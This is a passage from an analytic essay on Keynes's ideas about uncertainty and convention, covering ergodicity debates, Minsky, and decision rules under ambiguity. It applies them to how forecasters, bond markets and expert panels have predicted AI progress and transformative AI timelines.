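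A year later, however, Keynes wrote about conventions with more respect. In a memoir that Davis discusses, he criticised himself and his Cambridge friends for rejecting customary morals and conventions when they were young. He had come to see civilisation as a "thin precarious crust" that rules and conventions helped to preserve. But he was writing about how people should behave, and a convention that is useful for that purpose may still be a bad way to predict the price of copper.

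An investor who follows the convention without believing it, as Keynes described in chapter 12, isn't deceiving herself. Winslow's reading fits much better for an investor who treats today's copper price as knowledge and borrows heavily because of it.

### Can the past reveal the odds?

George Shackle thought that businesspeople who claim to base their investments on knowledge are deceiving themselves. In his view, nobody can know the future, because people's choices have yet to create it. People can only imagine what might happen, and their hopes and fears affect what they imagine. He was especially interested in what he called crucial decisions, which permanently change the situation that gave rise to them. Napoleon could not fight the Battle of Waterloo a hundred times to find out how often the Prussians would arrive too late. Similarly, a firm that builds the first railway across a region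 can't learn the odds of success by repeating the experiment.

Paul Davidson expressed a similar idea in the language of statistics. In an ergodic process, the average over a long period is the same as the average across many cases at one moment. Rolling a fair die is ergodic, so anyone who keeps a long enough record can discover the odds. He argued that most economists assume the economy works like this. INET's *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics* sets out his objection that this assumption makes the future "already predetermined". Davidson thought crucial decisions destroy whatever odds existed before, so past data can't reveal the future of a changing economy.

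O'Donnell rejected this account in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (2014). He argued that an observer would need an infinitely long record to tell whether a process is ergodic, because its averages might take ten thousand years or far longer to settle. If so, nobody, including Davidson, could know that the economy is non-ergodic. O'Donnell instead traced uncertainty to the limits of human knowledge and reasoning. Voss replied that if people needed infinite evidence, they could never accept any hypothesis, even that the sun will rise tomorrow. That is a fair answer to the demand for certainty, but Davidson still needs finite evidence that the economy is non-ergodic.

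The definition is also a problem, because non-ergodicity isn't the same thing as uncertainty in Keynes's sense. Suppose someone picks one of two biased coins at random and then tosses it forever. One lands heads 30 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run average depends on which coin she picked, yet nothing about it changes and anyone who knows the two coins can calculate the odds. The statistician Cosma Shalizi made a related complaint in *On an Example of Vienneau's* (2010), accusing post-Keynesians of misunderstanding ergodic theory. Davidson could still be right that new inventions and institutions make old data a poor guide.

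Davidson (2015), in *A rejoinder to O'Donnell's critique of the ergodic/nonergodic explanation of Keynes's concept*, wrote that Keynes had dropped the assumption that everything is ergodic without assuming that nothing is. He also objected that if uncertainty comes from human limits, government officials have those limits too, which he thought implicitly supported the laissez-faire view that they should leave markets alone. This may be an unwelcome consequence of O'Donnell's theory, but it doesn't show that the theory is false.

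### Does economics have anything left to say?

In the 1970s the British economist Alan Coddington objected that this sort of uncertainty would leave economists with nothing to say. If people's expectations have no sound basis and can change at any moment, it is hard to see how a theory could explain what people will do. Robert Lucas, a leading American macroeconomist, agreed that "in cases of uncertainty, economic reasoning will be of no value", as Arena and Nasica quote him. Lucas took this as a reason to study situations in which people can learn the odds.

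James Crotty answered with the idea of conditional stability, in an essay reprinted as *Are Keynesian Uncertainty and Macrotheory Compatible?* (2017). He argued that conventions and institutions can keep behaviour fairly regular for long periods, and that economists can model this behaviour. But the models hold only as long as the conventions do, so economists have reason to distrust them when a convention is weakening.

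The American economist Hyman Minsky went further and tried to explain how stability undermines itself. In Arena and Nasica's account of his theory, a bank whose customers repay their loans becomes more confident in its methods, even if it expected them to repay. It then accepts smaller margins of safety and lends more, and other banks do the same. After enough good years, many borrowers owe so much that a modest disappointment can cause a crisis. This can happen without anyone being euphoric or knowing the probability of a crash. Minsky's theory is a good reply to Coddington because it describes a definite process that economists can look for in banks' accounts, although they can't use it to predict when the crisis will come.

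### Rules of the road and rules of valuation

Game theorists have a much simpler view of conventions. They treat a convention as a solution to a coordination problem, in which people mainly need to make choices that fit together. Robert Sugden, a British economist, defines it as any stable equilibrium in a game that has at least two such equilibria. Driving on the left is an example, because no driver gains by switching sides alone, but driving on the right would have worked equally well. Following such a convention is plainly reasonable, because people only need to be right about what the others will do.

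Bessis, de Larquier and Latsis, in *Are conventions solutions?*, argue that this isn't what Keynes meant. Sugden's drivers know their options and what will follow from each, but Keynes's investors don't, and agreeing on a value for the mine won't tell them what it will earn. Bessis and his co-authors contrast the game theorists with a French school, the *économie des conventions*, whose members see a convention as an interpretation that people assume others share and keep testing by acting on it. A quality label on cheese, for instance, lets buyers and sellers treat very different products as equivalent, but only while they accept the standard behind it.

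The French school also argues that people notice trouble too late because each time a convention works, they become more confident in it and less likely to question it. When problems appear, people tend to play them down and carry on as before. This resembles Minsky's account of banks, and it suggests that a long record of success may be weaker evidence for a convention than it looks.

The stock market seems to involve both kinds of convention, since a trader who will sell tomorrow mainly has to match other people, while a long-term owner has to be right about earnings.

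### Deciding without the convention

Someone who distrusts the convention still has to decide. In July 1938, Keynes wrote to Hugh Townshend that people presumably arrive at figures by ranking their options, using the few that have numbers as a standard for the rest, but that "there is an arbitrary element in the situation". In December he added that people often face many alternatives, "none of which is demonstrably more 'rational' than the others". They fall back on habit, instinct, desire or will to avoid the fate of Buridan's ass, which starved between two equal piles of hay.

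Zappia thinks Keynes's work also points towards better methods, which he calls "impolite techniques" in contrast to the polite ones of the boardroom. In 1921 Keynes had already suggested multiplying a possible gain by a coefficient that takes account of the weight of evidence as well as the probability:

*c* = 2*pw* ÷ [(1 + *q*)(1 + *w*)],

where *p* is the probability of the gain, *q* is 1 − *p*, and *w* is the weight of the evidence, from 0 to 1. Take an even chance of winning £90. Its ordinary expected value is £45, but Keynes's formula values it at £30 if the evidence is complete and £20 if *w* is one half. The formula still needs exact figures for both probability and weight, so it can't help when there are none.

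Later decision theorists developed rules that need only a range of probabilities. Suppose an investor can say no more than that the chance of copper staying expensive is between 0.3 and 0.6. She has three options:

| Option | Result if copper stays expensive | Result if it does not | Average result at 0.3 | Average result at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the mine | +£100 | −£50 | −£5 | +£40 |
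| Buy a share in a smelter | +£50 | −£10 | +£8 | +£26 |
| Buy a bond | +£5 | +£5 | +£5 | +£5 |

Under a rule from Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, she compares the lowest average for each option and chooses the option where it is highest, which is the smelter. If she can't even give a range, she can use Abraham Wald's maximin rule, which compares only the worst possible results and leads her to the bond. Neither rule requires her to copy anybody or pretend to know the exact odds. Zappia notes that rules of this kind can also explain why a cautious investor will neither buy an asset nor bet against it over a range of prices.

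These rules are another answer to Coddington, since they let economists model choices without exact probabilities. But the investor needs some basis for the range, and Keynes might have asked what evidence supports 0.3 rather than 0.2. The rules are also very cautious. If everyone judged a new business by its worst case, hardly anyone would start one. The letters show that Keynes was interested in such methods, but his remark about equally rational alternatives makes it doubtful that he would have endorsed any single rule.

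Keynes used a simpler method when he invested for King's College, Cambridge, and the Provincial Insurance Company. In 1934 he told the insurer's managing director that the right method was to put fairly large sums into businesses "which one thinks one knows something about" and whose managers one trusts. He thought it was a mistake to spread money among many businesses one knew little about. Zappia reports that Keynes consistently beat the market from the early 1930s onwards. Keynes had persuaded the fellows of King's to let him invest more of the college's money at his own discretion, which left him freer than most professional investors to be unconventional.

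## What does the account say about forecasting an abrupt change from AI?

Few people have applied Keynes's ideas about uncertainty to AI. His biographer, Skidelsky, did so in *Keynes for Our Times* (2026), one of Skidelsky's last articles. He began with AI's tendency to make confident statements that are often wrong, then used Keynes's account of conventions and the flight into cash to explain financial crises such as the one in 2008. He didn't discuss when AI might transform the economy. Spitz and Desbiey, in *The future of risk and insurability in the era of systemic disruption*, used Knight's and Keynes's distinction between risk and uncertainty to argue that unprecedented events are undermining insurers' older models.

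Smith (2016), in *Idealizations of Uncertainty, and Lessons from Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI systems without human help were no closer to solving the problems of Keynesian uncertainty. They have since become good forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts them about level with people with outstanding forecasting records. But a test can only score questions whose answers are known, so it can't show whether people or machines can forecast 2050.

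Linking the research on AI forecasts to Keynes's three techniques is an analogy, because the researchers weren't testing his ideas. If the analogy holds, we would expect forecasters to assume that things will stay much as they are, trust market prices to reflect what is coming, and adopt one another's opinions. They would then be slow to foresee a discontinuous change, meaning one much larger or faster than they would expect from the previous trend.

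### Projecting the present forward

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in the subjects of the questions and others superforecasters, chosen for their forecasting records. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve:

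| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam across many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On average, superforecasters gave these outcomes a probability of 9.7 per cent and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups expected slower progress.

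In the same tournament, the superforecasters and experts expected too much change in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. People who were simply projecting the present forward would not have overestimated change by this much. They might have done better with that approach, since over all 38 questions individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that assumed no change, or another that extended the current trend.

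Those two rules are both ways of assuming that the present will continue, and they can give very different answers. Suppose an index of AI performance stands at 100 and has been growing by 20 per cent a year. If the level persists, the index will still be 100 in five years. If the trend persists, it will be

100 × 1.2⁵ ≈ 249.

Someone who expects the level to stay the same will be astonished by 249, even though nothing discontinuous has happened. Keynes's "existing state of affairs" sounds more like the level, but an investor who assumes that past growth will continue is also relying on a convention.

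Many AI forecasters now project trends, and over short periods this has worked fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On a test of practical machine-learning research, they forecast 1.1 and the result was 1.13. They overestimated progress on one programming test (88 per cent forecast, about 81 actual) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual).

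The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, and it reached $30.4 billion. An outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion explains only part of the error. Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. This was a discontinuous change in the sense used here, and people who already expected AI to transform the world within a few years failed to predict it.

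### A forecast of 2050 in a world of 2026

The best recent source for longer-range forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports the views of a panel questioned in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when a commercially available AI system would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in their work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

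Both groups gave only an 80 per cent chance that it will happen this century. Assuming it does, the median expert put the chance of it happening at 25 per cent by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying each by 0.8 gives overall chances of about 20, 40 and 60 per cent, so an even chance comes some time after 2050. Even a 20 per cent chance by 2039 is hardly a forecast that the present will continue.

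AI was already doing some of this work extremely well by late 2026. Aaronson (November 2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, discussed AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a central problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. But Decrypt (October 2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, reported that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute. Solving famous problems doesn't refute a median of 2050 for AI matching strong professionals in every such occupation, but it makes that date harder to defend by citing the difficulty of the remaining intellectual problems.

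The panel underestimated the pace of AI progress in at least one shorter-term forecast. The evaluation group METR estimates the length of the longest software task that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. When the survey opened, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the experts expected by December had occurred by 8 May.

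### Convention or caution?

Convention might explain these errors. All four AI results in the tournament went the same way, and the experts made the same kind of mistake as the superforecasters. Some of the reasons people gave in the 2025 survey also sound like Keynes's description. According to Epoch AI, several of those who underestimated the cybersecurity scores had stressed how hard the test was without extending the existing trend. In his population lecture, Keynes complained that people resist acting on changes they have definite reasons to expect, and a visible trend is such a reason.

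But there was also a good case for caution. In 1965 the American AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Others made similar predictions later, and a forecaster who ignored them all would have had an excellent record for decades. Promising technologies often disappoint, as the hydrogen forecasts show.

It is also hard to say how bad the tournament forecasts were. Imagine someone who held the superforecasters' four probabilities. If the outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening was

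0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 3 in 100,000. But the same advances in language models helped with several of them. If they had depended entirely on one breakthrough, the joint chance could have been as high as 2.3 per cent, the probability of the least likely outcome. This would still be an embarrassing miss, but it would count as one mistake, not four.

How people respond to new evidence is a better test, because a cautious forecaster should revise her opinion when AI keeps beating expectations. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel in both 2025 and 2026 how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and farming a 9. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. They were learning, which fits caution better than blind habit. But 74 per cent of participants stayed within one point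 of their earlier answer, and nobody yet knows whether the forecasters have moved far enough.

### What do interest rates say?

The second technique Keynes described is to assume that current prices correctly sum up future prospects. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based a forecast about AI on nearly the same assumption. They argued that if investors expected AI to soon bring either very fast growth or human extinction, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be high.

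People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and more reason to borrow. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save either. In both cases less money is available to lend, so borrowers must pay more for it. The usual formula is

r = ρ + γg,

where *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, ρ measures how much people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and γ measures how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time. Let ρ be 1 per cent and γ be 1. Growth of 2 per cent then gives a rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 10 per cent gives 11 per cent. Extinction works through ρ. With growth still at 2 per cent, an extinction risk of 5 per cent a year would raise the rate from 3 per cent to about 8 per cent.

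Actual rates were far lower. At the end of 2022, the American government could borrow for thirty years at a real rate of 1.6 per cent, and in 2021 Britain had sold a fifty-year bond at −2.4 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI is unlikely for several decades or the bond market is badly wrong. They found some support in historical data for the link between interest rates and later growth. For the risk of extinction, they had to rely on evidence of how individuals behave when their life expectancy changes, such as people in Malawi saving more after a new AIDS treatment raised theirs.

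Critics replied that a price can only reflect questions that traders have considered. Firms that trade shares study companies' products and managers, but perhaps hardly anyone who trades thirty-year bonds had asked whether AI would cause explosive growth. If a few had, their trades would be too small to move the price. Defenders of the argument answered that AI was widely known, and that anyone who foresaw high rates could profit by borrowing cheaply. But the profit comes only when other investors change their minds, which is the difficulty Keynes saw for long-term investors.

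Keynes would also have had a more basic objection to a formula that leaves out people's desire to hold cash, because he thought interest was the reward for parting with it.

More recent evidence suggests that bond traders do not ignore AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) now covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading companies released major models. Yields on long-term American government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which users of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, expected general AI sooner. The changes around the other 13 were too small to distinguish from chance.

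The simple formula implies the opposite for good news about AI. In a model of the same kind with γ = 2, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because the formula multiplies growth by 2. On this reading, investors became more pessimistic about growth or thought extreme outcomes less likely whenever AI improved faster than expected.

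Several economists have offered other explanations:

- The people who buy safe bonds may not be those who gain from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca's model, in which growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent while the risk-free interest rate falls almost to zero.
- AI may make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, argue that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of American government debt.
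- The type of model may matter. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compared models that anyone can download with models that companies keep to themselves. Yields rose around releases of the former and fell around releases of the latter.

Real rates have risen since 2020, but AI news does not appear to explain the rise, which weakens it as evidence for the original argument. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied estimates of the natural rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. These estimates had risen by about 1 percentage point, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. The rise therefore happened at other times, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle.

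Bond prices therefore seem to reflect some of investors' expectations about AI, but economists can't agree on what those expectations are. Yields could fall by the same amount because investors expect AI to disappoint or because they expect it to rescue the government's finances, so a low interest rate is poor evidence that nothing abrupt is coming.

### Forecasters who listen to one another

Someone with no view of her own about AI can reasonably adopt the crowd's forecast. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it was also more accurate than assuming no change, but it was no more accurate than extending the trend. A median improves accuracy because people's mistakes partly cancel out, which depends on their making different mistakes.

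Deference can remove those differences without anyone noticing. Suppose two forecasters privately expect transformative AI in 2030 and 2050. Each respects the other's judgment, moves halfway toward the other's date, and publishes 2040. Their average hasn't changed, but a newcomer now sees two experts agreeing and concludes that the date is fairly well established. In the copying model, followers hid their own evidence by making the same choice as everyone else. Here the forecasters also hide how uncertain the question is. To avoid this, some forecasters publish a figure close to the one they would give without considering other people's opinions.

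This problem affects people who expect change soon as much as those who don't. Respondents to the 2025 survey were recruited mainly through one newsletter and posts on X, and 90 per cent of them expected machines to surpass human workers by 2040. In a group like that, a date in the 2030s can be the conventional judgment and 2070 an eccentric one. Forecasters may also agree because they use the same data. The AI Futures Project, whose members expect change soon, reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its dates had become slightly earlier. Its original model relied on METR's measurements of task length, which the Institute's panel was also asked to forecast. If those measurements are misleading, many apparently separate forecasts could be wrong together, as in the laboratory markets.

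The panel's question has something in common with Keynes's newspaper competition. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when more than half of the panellists would agree that AI had met the standard, so forecasters had to predict average opinion as well as AI's abilities. The definition is strict enough to keep the panel's opinion close to what AI can do, but the two could differ if panellists disagree about borderline cases.

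Deferring only to people with good records so far doesn't help a newcomer much with the largest questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### Should anyone give a number?

That result supports the view that forecasters should stop putting probabilities on such questions. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there is no good basis for a probability of human extinction from AI. There are no similar past cases to count and no established theory to calculate it from. That leaves personal judgment, but nobody has a checkable record of predicting such events. Narayanan and Kapoor thought a precise figure makes a guess seem more authoritative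 than it is, and that governments should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of views about the risk. Their argument is very close to Keynes's about the price of copper.

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), the American blogger Scott Alexander criticised the economist Tyler Cowen for arguing, as Alexander read him, that we needn't worry that AI will kill us because nobody can predict what it will do. Alexander replied that if a huge alien spaceship were approaching Earth, we would have no idea what would happen, but we wouldn't conclude that we were safe. Keynes's convention of assuming that things will go on as before helps explain why people easily make this mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor don't make it, since they want policies that would help even if the danger turned out to be real.

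Alexander also suggested that someone totally ignorant about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. This leads to the kind of absurdity that Keynes found in the principle of indifference. Someone with no idea when AI will surpass top professionals would have to give 50 per cent each to the 2030s, the 2040s and some later date, which adds up to 150 per cent. But Alexander's warning about safety doesn't depend on this rule.

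The best argument for numbers is that other people can check them. If the superforecasters had only called an olympiad gold medal by 2025 "unlikely", nobody could have shown how far off they were, or that the experts had done somewhat better. This works for questions that will be answered within a few years. For a single event that may happen in 2050 or never, a wide range is more honest than a date. Daniel Kokotajlo, a prominent forecaster at the AI Futures Project, has given 2030 as his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His 80 per cent range runs from 2027 to beyond 2050, so the median alone makes him sound much surer than he is.

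Keynes did sometimes forecast the distant future. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (Keynes, 1930), written in the middle of a slump, predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years, which is growth of between 1.4 and 2.1 per cent a year. He rejected the pessimism of the moment and projected the longer trend of invention and investment, so he assumed that the present would continue in the sense of 249 rather than 100. He gave a range but no probability. He also thought the economic problem might be solved within the century if there were no important wars and no important increase in population.

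Neither condition held, yet incomes per head in Britain and the United States have risen by amounts within the range he predicted. His suggestion that people might work fifteen hours a week has proved much less accurate. He thought even greater progress was possible, but he expected the change to come gradually, "not as a catastrophe".
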